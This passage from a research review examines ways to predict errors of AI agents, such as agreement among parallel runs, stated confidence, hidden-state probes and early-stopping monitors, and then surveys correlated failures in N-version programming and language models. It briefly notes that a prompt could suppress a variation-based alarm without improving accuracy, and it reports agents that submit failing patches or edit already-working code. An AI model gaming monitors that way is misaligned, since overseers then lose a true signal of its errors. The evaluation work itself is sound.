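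The comparison used only 19 tasks and did not control for task difficulty or differences between models. Llama 3.3 70B had a much lower similarity score than the other five models, so some of the gap may come from comparing a weaker model with stronger ones. The p-values printed for the two correlations also don't match the number of model-task combinations. They fit about 75, but six models and 19 tasks make 114. Yagubyan concedes that the rubric is not a full evaluation and suggests having people judge a random sample of 200 runs.

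### Tests on newer models and longer tasks

Two independent groups have since tested these measures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, ran three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B) ten times on each of 502 tasks. The tasks came from ALFWorld (a household simulated in text), AppWorld (where the agent operates simulated apps by writing code) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). A task counted as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded. The table gives the AUROC for each benchmark, averaged over the three models.

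| Measure | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct action sequences (Mehta) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Tool sequence similarity (Yagubyan) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Argument consistency (Yagubyan) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Comparison of actions in the same situation (Ma and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

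Counting distinct sequences predicted errors no better than guessing on AppWorld. Runs there averaged 16 to 28 steps, depending on the model, compared with four or five for Mehta's factual questions. In AppWorld's longer runs, nearly every sequence is likely to differ somewhere, so the count is about the same for easy and hard tasks. Argument consistency was a better predictor than tool sequence similarity on average, although it had no relation to success in Yagubyan's data. The AppWorld test did not include agreement on final answers, which was the better signal for three of Mehta's four models.

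The measure that Ma and colleagues propose compares what the copies do when they are in the same situation, whatever the step number. A program first merges equivalent states from different runs, where a state covers the condition of the environment and what the agent has already learned. At each state that at least two runs visit, it computes S, the share of pairs of runs that take exactly the same action. If n is the number of runs that visit a state, the overall score is

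Σ n S / (total number of actions in all runs)

with S set to zero for states that only one run visits. In the original lamp case, all three copies start by searching the order, which contributes 3 × 1. After the search, two open the policy and one proposes 55 dollars, so one pair in three agrees and the contribution is 3 × 1/3. The two copies that have read the policy both propose 40 dollars, which adds 2 × 1. The total is 6 out of 8 actions, or 0.75. If the third copy instead reads the policy first and ends up proposing 40 dollars, the score is 0.67, provided that the program treats the two lookups as the same knowledge in either order. The harmless reordering still looks worse than the wrong refund, but by less than under tool sequence similarity.

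This measure did best in most of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, though its inventors ran the comparison. It also requires someone to define equivalent states for each environment. It was weak on WebShop, where runs tend to search, open a product, choose options and buy in that order, whether or not they buy the right product.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested how well agreement between runs predicts whether a customer-service agent has succeeded. They used the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, and BFCL-v4, a set of multi-turn tool-use tasks. Five models did each task once at temperature zero and three more times at 0.7, and the first run was compared with the other three. Bouchard and Chauhan used three kinds of comparison: the agents' actions, their closing messages, and another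 language model's judgment of whether pairs of runs had reached the same outcome. For each model and dataset, they took the AUROC of the best measure of each kind, then averaged the results. The averages were 0.705 for actions, 0.603 for closing messages and 0.686 for the language model's judgments. Taking the best measure favoured actions, which had four measures to choose from, while the judgment method had only one.

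Results varied widely around the averages. The judging method reached 0.868 for one model on airline tasks but only 0.342 for another on telecom tasks. That second model succeeded on telecom tasks only 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another. The airline set has 50 tasks, and even in the larger comparisons the typical margin of error was about ±0.10. The simulated customer may also have behaved differently from run to run, so some of the disagreement may not have come from the agent. Neither group tested agents that operate a computer through its screen.

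Some of the unevenness may be unavoidable. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hesitate at a step because it does not know what to do or because several actions would work. Disagreement between runs looks the same in both cases.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

Asking an agent to rate its own work takes one extra model call, while comparing parallel runs takes several extra runs, which are worth paying for only if disagreement predicts errors better than self-ratings do. Mehta tested this on 100 questions with five runs each, asking the model for a rating from 0 to 100 after each run. Disagreement predicted errors better than self-ratings for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.651 versus 0.522 for Claude, 0.734 versus 0.547 for GPT-5, and 0.739 versus 0.481 for Llama. Combining the two signals did not improve on disagreement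 alone.

The newer tests do not show such a clear win. Ma and colleagues found that stated confidence beat every older measure of disagreement on average. Bouchard and Chauhan found that self-assessment did about as well as comparing actions (0.691 against 0.705), and they recommend self-assessment as the cheap option. How the model was asked may explain part of the difference. Both groups asked it for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the run had succeeded and the probability that the verdict was right. Bouchard and Chauhan also showed it the shop's or airline's policy again. Ma and colleagues collected a verdict on each of the ten runs, so their figure may be higher than a single self-assessment would give.

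An agent's stated confidence is no more dependable than disagreement, however. Oh and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.69 from the stated confidence of GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks. They did not test disagreement, which they consider too expensive for long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tracked four models over up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

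When a provider discloses the model's token probabilities, using them takes even less computation. For single tool calls, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports that simple scores based on these probabilities mostly beat entropy computed from several samples. That advantage does not seem to extend to whole runs. Bouchard and Chauhan tried many ways of combining the probabilities across a run, and 91 of their 240 results were worse than guessing.

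### How old are the tested models?

None of these studies covers a leading model of autumn 2026. The newest models Mehta tested date from the second half of 2025, and the newest Yagubyan tested date from the first half. Their developers have since replaced them with new generations. Ma and colleagues tested models from 2026, but only small or medium-sized ones. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models, ranging from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to the newer MiniMax-M3.

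The age of the models matters because disagreement may predict errors less well as agents improve. Among Mehta's four models, AUROC was lower for the more accurate ones, rising from Claude, the most accurate, through GPT-5 and Llama to Gemini, the least accurate. In contrast, on the household tasks of Ma and colleagues, the number of distinct sequences predicted errors least well for GPT-5.4-mini, which succeeded in only 54% of its runs, and better for the two more successful models. With so few models in each comparison, it is unclear which result would hold for current agents.

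## How early in a run does disagreement become informative?

Mehta's original proposal, to act as soon as the copies begin to differ, only makes sense if early disagreement predicts errors. Researchers have also measured when copies first differ, and whether partial runs reveal how varied the full runs will be, but those results aren't evidence about errors. In the lamp case, we can't tell whether 40 dollars is the right refund from the fact that the copies first differ at step 2, or that one run is one step shorter than the others.

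### Mehta's two versions

In the February version, Mehta looked for the step at which ten runs first differed on each of 100 questions, using only Llama 3.1 70B, the most variable of that version's three models. All ten runs took the same actions on 14 questions. Of the other 86, 59 first split at step 2 (the paper's 69%), 26 split later, and one split at step 1. Llama was right in 71.7% of its runs on the questions that split at step 2 and in 85.8% on those that split later. Mehta inferred that an answer is less likely to be correct if the runs diverge early.

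The revised version covers 200 questions and four models, and reports early divergence as a share of all questions instead of only those that diverged. Llama's runs had split by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The rate across all four models was 18.8%, which implies roughly 15% for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama's February figure was 69%, but it is 60% when calculated as a share of all questions. The change of denominator therefore explains about half of the apparent drop from 69% to 50.5%, and the added questions presumably explain the rest.

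For Claude and GPT-5, the low rate of early splits limits how many errors an early trigger could catch. Early splits occurred on 4% to 6% of the 200 questions, or 8 to 12 questions, while the majority answer was wrong on 33 questions for Claude and 39 for GPT-5. Even if every early split fell on a wrong answer, the trigger would miss nearly two thirds of Claude's errors and a larger share of GPT-5's. Catching that many would also require ten copies, since three copies split early less often.

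Llama has the opposite problem, because it also splits early on many questions that it gets right. If the February figures are accurate, an alarm that fires on any split by step 2 would flag about 75% of Llama's wrong runs and 55% of its correct ones, for an AUROC of about 0.60. Even that may be too high, because Mehta reports no significance test for the gap between 71.7% and 85.8%, and with 59 questions in one group and 26 in the other, chance could plausibly produce it. The revised version repeats both percentages although the number of questions had doubled, so they probably still describe the first 100.

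Mehta then tested, again on 100 questions, whether the share of pairs of runs that agreed at step 2 predicted whether the majority answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. If Claude was wrong on about 17 of the 100 questions, as its overall error rate suggests, the margin of error on its AUROC is around ±0.15. Early agreement could therefore be a weak signal for Claude and Gemini, but the data don't support a strong one.

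The agreement figures seem to use a stricter definition of an action than the divergence figures. Claude's average agreement at step 2 was 0.74, but it would have to be close to 0.9 or higher if its runs had split by then on only 4% to 6% of questions. Perhaps the agreement figures compare the text of each search, while the divergence figures compare only which tool the agent chose. A designer who wanted to copy either measure would have to find out which one the near-chance results are based on.

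These results remove the main reason to act before the parallel runs finish. In the revised version, Mehta calls agreement on final answers the stronger signal of failure and bases the practical advice on three completed runs.

### Checking only the first two tool calls

Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred within the first two steps, and advises developers to compare only the first one or two tool calls with a reference run, a stored example of how the task should go. This check needs no parallel runs, but someone has to supply a good reference for each kind of task.

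The 60% is a share of first differences, so it doesn't measure how many errors the check would catch. The tasks were also short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones. In a run of three calls, two thirds of first differences would occur in the first two steps even if the first difference were equally likely at every step.

Yagubyan's link between tool sequence similarity and success comes from comparing whole runs, so it doesn't clearly support the advice. For example, a refund agent could search the order, open the policy, and then stop without proposing a payment. Its first two calls would match the reference exactly, even though the run failed.

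Early differences can also come from the wording of the request. Four of Yagubyan's 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Average tool sequence similarity was 0.79 on the vague tasks and 0.89 on the rest, and argument consistency was 0.52 on the vague tasks and 0.72 on the rest. Copies may diverge immediately on such a request without any of them making a mistake. An alarm might still be useful if the reviewer responds by asking the customer what they meant.

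### Predicting how much the runs will vary

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to tell partway through a set of runs how much they would vary by the end. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. In this model, each list has 8,192 numbers. If a and b are the hidden states of two runs at the last token of the same step, their cosine similarity is

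(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta averaged it over all pairs of runs and compared that average with the coefficient of variation of the runs' step counts.

In Llama's runs on HotpotQA, questions with more similar hidden states across runs at step 4 had less variable step counts, with a correlation of −0.35. The relationship was absent at steps 1 and 2 and began to appear at step 3. It also held for Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.65) and Phi-3 Medium (−0.36), and for Llama on the StrategyQA questions, where it peaked at step 3 (−0.83). Step 4 can be late in a run, though. On about a third of the HotpotQA questions, fewer than two of Llama's ten runs had usable data at step 5, presumably because most had already finished.

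A classifier given three partial runs predicted which questions would have variable runs with an AUROC of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94). This figure appears to come from the easier of two tests, which included only the steadiest fifth and the most variable fifth of the questions. With all ten runs, the same kind of classifier scored 0.97 on the easier test but 0.73 when sorting every question into the steadier or the more variable half. A live system would also have to handle the questions in the middle, so 0.81 probably overstates what three partial runs would achieve there.

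Predicting variability did not help to predict errors. Mehta and Datta trained simple classifiers to judge from the hidden states whether a run was correct, and the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.56. Llama's hidden states were also at least as similar on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions it answered correctly in at least eight of ten runs, and 0.932 on the 21 questions where it was right in at most two runs but gave the same answer in at least six. The difference was not statistically significant.

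Much of the similarity in hidden states arises because runs that have retrieved the same documents contain much of the same text. Mehta and Datta compared the words in the documents and search results that the runs had seen in their first three steps. This overlap correlated with variability at −0.63, more strongly than hidden-state similarity did. After controlling for the overlap, they found no significant correlation between hidden-state similarity and variability. Comparing the retrieved text could therefore be enough to predict variability, and it works with closed models and can be done a step earlier.

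Mehta and Datta also tried to make the runs more uniform by adding an instruction at step 3 to commit to one strategy. Step counts varied 28% less than with neutral filler text of the same length and 15% less than with the ordinary agent, though the latter difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it. A developer could apparently use this instruction to stop a variation-based alarm from triggering without making the agent more accurate. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in general because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

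### Atropos and the switch to a stronger model

*Atropos* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) tries to predict errors from unfinished parallel runs. The system starts a task several times on a small, cheap model, as for majority voting. According to a Korean-language summary of the paper, it represents the runs' reasoning as a graph partway through, and a graph neural network classifies the task as likely to succeed or fail. In the lamp example, the graph might show three copies passing through the order search, with two continuing to the policy and one going straight to the payment. The classifier has to learn from earlier tasks which graph shapes tend to end in failure, so it can treat some splits as harmless, which a simple count of differences cannot do.

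If the classifier predicts failure, Atropos can stop the small model and let a stronger one continue, which Kim and Yoo call a hotswap. The stronger model receives the small model's context, which contains the task and the steps so far. This is technically easy because a language model keeps no memory between calls and needs the whole context each time anyway. The summary gives Llama-3-8B and Mixtral as examples of the small model and GPT-4o as the strong one, all of which later generations have replaced. Handing over the context avoids repeating the early steps, but it also passes on any mistakes in them. If the small model has misread the refund policy, the stronger one starts from that misreading unless it checks the policy again.

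COINSE's *Atropos is accepted to ISSTA 2026* (2026), an announcement by Kim and Yoo's research group, reports results for three software agents. Atropos reached 74.35% of the large commercial model's performance, or about a quarter fewer successes, at 23.9% of its cost.

These two percentages reflect both the failure prediction and the model switch, so they do not measure how accurate the prediction is. Suppose the small model costs nothing to run and a switched task costs as much as running it on the large model from the start. A system that switched 23.9% of tasks at random would reach the same 74.35% if the small model alone achieved about 66% of the large model's performance. The further the small model falls below 66%, the more the prediction contributed to the result.

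### Predicting failure from a single run

Other monitors check a single run for signs of failure, without using parallel copies. Like Atropos, they learn from earlier runs whose outcomes somebody has checked.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict whether a run would fail. They tested three small open models on WebShop and on TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts items from recipes. On TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, it rose from 0.59 to 0.90 between rounds 1 and 3 for Qwen3-1.7B, but stayed near chance until after round 2 for Llama-3.2-3B.

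These results seem inconsistent with those of Mehta and Datta, whose probes could not predict correctness at all, but the difference may be due to the tasks. In Mehta and Datta's data, the agent answered 64 of the 100 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten, so the probe mainly had to judge whether the agent could answer a question that the probe had never seen. In a crafting task, the request itself may contain more information about difficulty, such as how many recipes an item needs. If so, the probe is partly detecting task difficulty after one round, which is still useful for deciding when to stop.

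Ruan and colleagues check each run at up to six rounds and stop it when the probe's score crosses that round's threshold. False alarms add up over repeated checks. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue but stop different ones, only 96% get through both. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the six thresholds jointly so that a fixed share of successful runs passes every check. With that share at 90%, their system saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. At 95%, it saved between 14% and 45%. A trigger that compared parallel runs at every step would also need its thresholds set jointly.

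Guaranteeing a low rate of false alarms also takes data. To certify with 95% confidence that the system spares a share ρ of the successful runs, somebody needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(ρ)

successful runs that played no part in choosing the thresholds, and the system must spare every one of them. That means 59 runs for a share of 95% and 299 for 99%.

For comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained a second predictor on signals from outside the network's hidden states, such as token probabilities, output length and the number of error messages. It was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative around round 3 or 4, by which time more than a third of the runs had finished. Adding these signals to the probe did not improve it. None of these signals measures disagreement between parallel runs, but the result fits Mehta's finding that the first steps of a run contain little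 visible evidence of failure.

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses similar signals to save power when an agent runs on the user's own computer. Its monitor is a set of decision trees that uses the ten lowest token probabilities at each step, the length of the output, and how much each step repeats the one before. Each combination of agent, task and step has its own trained monitor. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult web questions and programming tasks, AgentStop reduced wasted energy by 15% to 20% while stopping fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Wasted energy here includes the energy used by the monitor itself and by runs it stopped by mistake.

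Providers of closed models do not expose hidden states, and many withhold token probabilities. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, need neither because they fine-tune small language models to read the agent's text. At step 5 and every third step after that, their monitor reads the step number and the last three actions with their results, then estimates the probability that the run will fail. They trained it on GPT models' runs on 4,867 programming tasks. They then tested it on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than any model in Mehta's study, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. At step 5, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65 for all four combinations of model and benchmark. Without fine-tuning, the monitor scored 0.49 and 0.45 on Luna's runs.

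A modest signal like this can still save money if the monitor is cheap. Let g be the share of the running cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the running cost, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if

g > m + r

For Luna on SWE-bench Verified, monitoring added about 1.5% to the cost. The monitor stopped only 5% of the failing runs and mistakenly stopped 1.0% of the successful ones, but together these stops saved about 7% of the running cost, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the monitoring instead, its checks cost $33.20, more than the full $28.44 cost of Luna's runs. Two extra copies would also add far more than 1.5%, even if they stopped at step 5, so early stopping alone is unlikely to save enough to cover their cost.

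The threshold did not carry over well to other tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, with the same agent and threshold, the cost per solved task fell by 24.2%, but the monitor stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed to these mistaken stops, since each check is another chance to cross the threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor stopped none of the failing runs and slightly raised the cost.

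### Would copies improve these monitors?

The methods ask for different things in advance, which may matter more to a designer than small differences in accuracy.

| Method | Runs per task | What it reads | Labelled runs for training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at step 2 (Mehta) | Ten | Actions | None | AUROC 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Atropos (Kim and Yoo) | Several | Graph of the partial runs | Yes | 74.35% of the large model's performance at 23.9% of the cost |
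| Probes (Ruan and colleagues) | One | Hidden states | Yes, from the same model and environment | AUROC from near chance to 0.86 after round 1 |
| AgentStop (Pham and colleagues) | One | Token probabilities and output text | Yes, for each agent, task and step | 15% to 20% less wasted energy |
| StopLoss (Liang and colleagues) | One | Text of the last three steps | Yes, from 4,867 tasks | AUROC 0.60 to 0.65 at step 5 |

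The results come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Mehta's measure is the only one that needs no labelled runs except to choose a threshold, but it also has the weakest evidence that it can predict errors early.

Training a monitor on checked outcomes can also help it catch consistent errors, which comparing parallel runs would miss however many there are. If the shop's agent often reads an outdated policy page, a monitor trained on many refunds that failed after a visit to that page can learn to flag the visit from a single run.

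Copies could still add information, because a single run does not show whether the agent would do the same thing again. If two of three copies open the policy and the third skips it, the difference draws attention to an omission that a monitor might not flag from the third run alone. None of the published results for the three single-run monitors includes such a comparison, so whether it would improve their predictions is unknown.

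Atropos uses both parallel runs and a trained classifier, but its main result does not show how much each contributes. The most direct test would be to train the same classifier twice, once on one partial run per task and once on several, and compare how well each predicts failure at the same step. Ruan and colleagues already recorded four runs of every WebShop task and eight of every TextCraft task, which would be enough to try this.

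## Which errors do the copies agree on?

Comparing copies cannot reveal an error that they all make. The copies share the same model weights, the same instructions and usually the same sources, so when the model is nearly certain to take a wrong step, almost every copy takes it. The cause can also be outside the model, as with the shop's outdated policy page.

### Consistent errors on factual questions

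Mehta counted a HotpotQA question as a consistent error if ten runs produced at most two different action sequences and the majority answer was wrong. These errors made up 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model. This definition doesn't require the final answers to match, so the table also shows how often three or five copies agreed on a wrong answer. Those two columns can be calculated from the accuracy and coverage of the unanimity rule.

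| Model | At most two sequences, majority wrong | Share of the model's errors | Three copies agree on a wrong answer | Five copies agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 61% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 46% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.0% | 32% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 25% | 6.9% | 5.0% |

Claude made the fewest errors, but comparing action sequences would miss most of them. The contrast with Llama is partly due to the definition, since a model whose runs rarely vary will produce more than two sequences on few questions, whether its answers are right or wrong. Gemini doesn't stand out by sequence count, but three of its copies agreed on a wrong answer more than twice as often as three copies of any other model.

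Some of these errors are scoring mistakes. The four models had 67 consistent errors in total, 52 of them on the 36 hardest questions. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers that the containment rule had rejected. If the same share applied to the other 15, true consistent errors would make up roughly 4% to 7% of the questions. Mehta defined a hard question as one on which the four models' average accuracy was below 40%, so a second model would often be wrong on the same questions, though not necessarily with the same answer.

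### Programming agents that fail every time

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often programming agents repeat a failure. (A March 2026 version had a different title and a smaller sample, so its figures differ.) Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, each time from a fresh copy of the project. The project's tests determined whether each patch, the agent's set of code changes, fixed the bug. A "silent semantic failure" is a task on which all five runs submitted a patch and none passed.

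| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs whose patch passed | Silent semantic failures, out of 50 tasks | Share of unsuccessful runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, so an operator who checked only for a submission would have counted every run as a success. Gemini's failures were easier to notice. On one task, all five of its runs repeated the same file-reading commands until they reached the 250-step limit. A simple check for repeated commands can catch that from a single run.

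Parallel runs can repeat the same misreading of a bug report, as they did with one bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The library silently changed the type of certain arrays when a user added them to a table, and the correct fix was to delete the four lines responsible. In all five runs, Claude instead added a warning about a future change and left the conversion in place. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way and also failed five times. Claude took 30 to 50 steps per run and GPT-5 only seven, but the extra steps did not lead Claude to reconsider.

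Mehta argues that agents generally rebuild the same wrong fix. On silent failures, the average text overlap between patches for the same task was 0.18 for Claude, 0.27 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Gemini and 0.26 for Llama, compared with 0.01 between patches for different tasks. That baseline is weak, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same file. Over all tasks, including solved ones, the average similarity was 0.13 for Claude, 0.29 for GPT-5, 0.42 for Gemini and 0.31 for Llama. If both sets of figures use the same text measure, as they appear to, the wrong patches were slightly less alike than usual for every model except Claude. High similarity between patches would then be a poor indicator of whether they work.

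It's also unclear how many of GPT-5's 19 silent failures a trigger would miss. Five patches can all fail and still behave differently from one another. Running them on the same inputs would reveal those differences, but Mehta did not try this.

Comparing step counts is no substitute for comparing the commands or patches themselves. Over the 200 combinations of model and task, variation in step counts had a correlation of only 0.14 with differences between the commands, and essentially none with differences between the patches. Claude had the steadiest step counts but the least similar patches. Silent failures tended to occur in shorter runs (correlation −0.26), but this may mostly reflect differences between models, because GPT-5 and Llama had the shortest runs on average and by far the most silent failures.

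Different models often failed on the same tasks. On 8 of the 50 tasks, every run of every model failed, and 7 tasks were silent failures for at least three models. Mehta calls these interpretation traps, where the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the fix. Tests that wrongly reject good patches would produce the same pattern, and Mehta concedes that the benchmark's tests are imperfect. The reported overlap between GPT-5 and Llama implies that 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also silent failures for Llama. Llama failed silently on so many tasks that chance alone would produce an overlap of about 12 or 13.

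Agents can also agree to act when nothing needs doing. In a smaller experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. Every model edited the working code in 60% to 90% of its runs. The shop would face the same problem if three copies all proposed a 40 dollar refund for a lamp it had already refunded.

### Why do more copies stop helping?

A simple model shows the effect of consistent errors on the unanimity rule. Suppose that the shop's agent always gets 60% of requests right and always gets 8% wrong in the same way. On the other 32%, each run is right with probability 0.7, and no two wrong runs ever propose the same amount. With k copies, where k is at least 2, the error rate among the requests that the rule accepts is

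0.08 / (0.60 + 0.08 + 0.32 × 0.7ᵏ)

| Copies | Coverage | Wrong refunds per 100 requests | Error rate among accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 17.6 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 8 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 8 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 8 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 8 | 11.6% |
| Unlimited | 68.0% | 8 | 11.8% |

The second copy exposes every error that varies between runs. After that, an extra copy can only withhold refunds on which the others had agreed correctly, while the 8 consistent errors remain. The error rate therefore rises as the number of accepted requests shrinks. (A retry can't fix those 8 either, because the agent gets them wrong every time.)

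The early minimum depends on the assumption that wrong answers never coincide. If all the wrong runs on an uncertain request propose the same amount, a few more copies are useful, because two or three may agree on that amount by chance. The error rate is then lowest at four copies, at 10.9%, and climbs towards the same 11.8% as more are added. Real agents probably fall between these two cases. In Mehta's HotpotQA data, moving from three unanimous copies to five still raised GPT-5's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered coverage by 7.1 points. The other models gained between 0.6 and 1.5 points in accuracy.

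For any agent that fits this model, the error rate settles at the share of tasks the agent always gets wrong divided by the share it always answers the same way. A designer can get below that limit only by changing the copies or adding a different kind of check.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models, with N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program independently, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. Predictions of very high reliability depended on the versions failing independently, so that two would rarely fail on the same input.

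Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

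About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases when precision is limited. The cosine fault made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared misunderstanding does not always cause a shared failure. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

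Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programs were too small and the testing too light, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had no data to support this and had not tested their own programs for independence. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which likewise found that failures were not independent.

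Counts of coincident failures can overstate how many errors a disagreement trigger would miss, because copies that fail together may give different wrong answers. If two copies of a refund agent propose different wrong amounts, the trigger fires. Mark Joseph, one of those former students, argued that a system produces a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that cannot produce an output has failed too. Their reply is fair for a flight computer, which must keep working, but a refund agent can stop and ask, so Joseph's objection matters more for a disagreement trigger than it did for voting.

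Voting helped even though the programs were not independent. According to the reply, combining three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, and in the NASA experiment it fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and Leveson objected to calculations that predicted larger gains by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption for software that must almost never fail. An agent that fails on one task in ten is much easier to test, because a few hundred checked tasks will show how often two versions fail together.

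### Would different models make different mistakes?

Using different models is the closest equivalent to hiring different programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, across five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of those 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

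Switching to another coding tool did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of different-tool pairs. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, although most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Excluding that program, single programs averaged 173 failures.

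*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of programs written by one model with groups written by different models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 competition problems. Voting among three programs from the same model produced 27% of the reliability improvement it would have brought if failures were independent, compared with 44% for three programs from different models. With five programs, the share fell to 24% for a single model and stayed at 44% for different models. The most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 97%, below the best single model's 98%.

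These results concern voting, and a disagreement trigger may do better. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs, most of them caused by the same flawed approach. Voting can't recover the right output if most programs are wrong, but comparing the outputs would still show that they differ.

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. The figures for the larger leaderboard were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more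 similar errors.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. This seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models had more distinctive failures in programming, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted matching answers only on questions that both models got wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, relative to their failure rates. Some of the questions that strong models still miss may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case the models would agree because they are right.

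Disagreement can be a useful trigger even where majority voting does poorly, as a test on legal questions shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a trigger that fired on any disagreement would have missed a shared wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. It would also have fired whenever the weakest model alone was wrong, so a designer would have to weigh those false alarms against the errors caught.

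### Different prompts and different information

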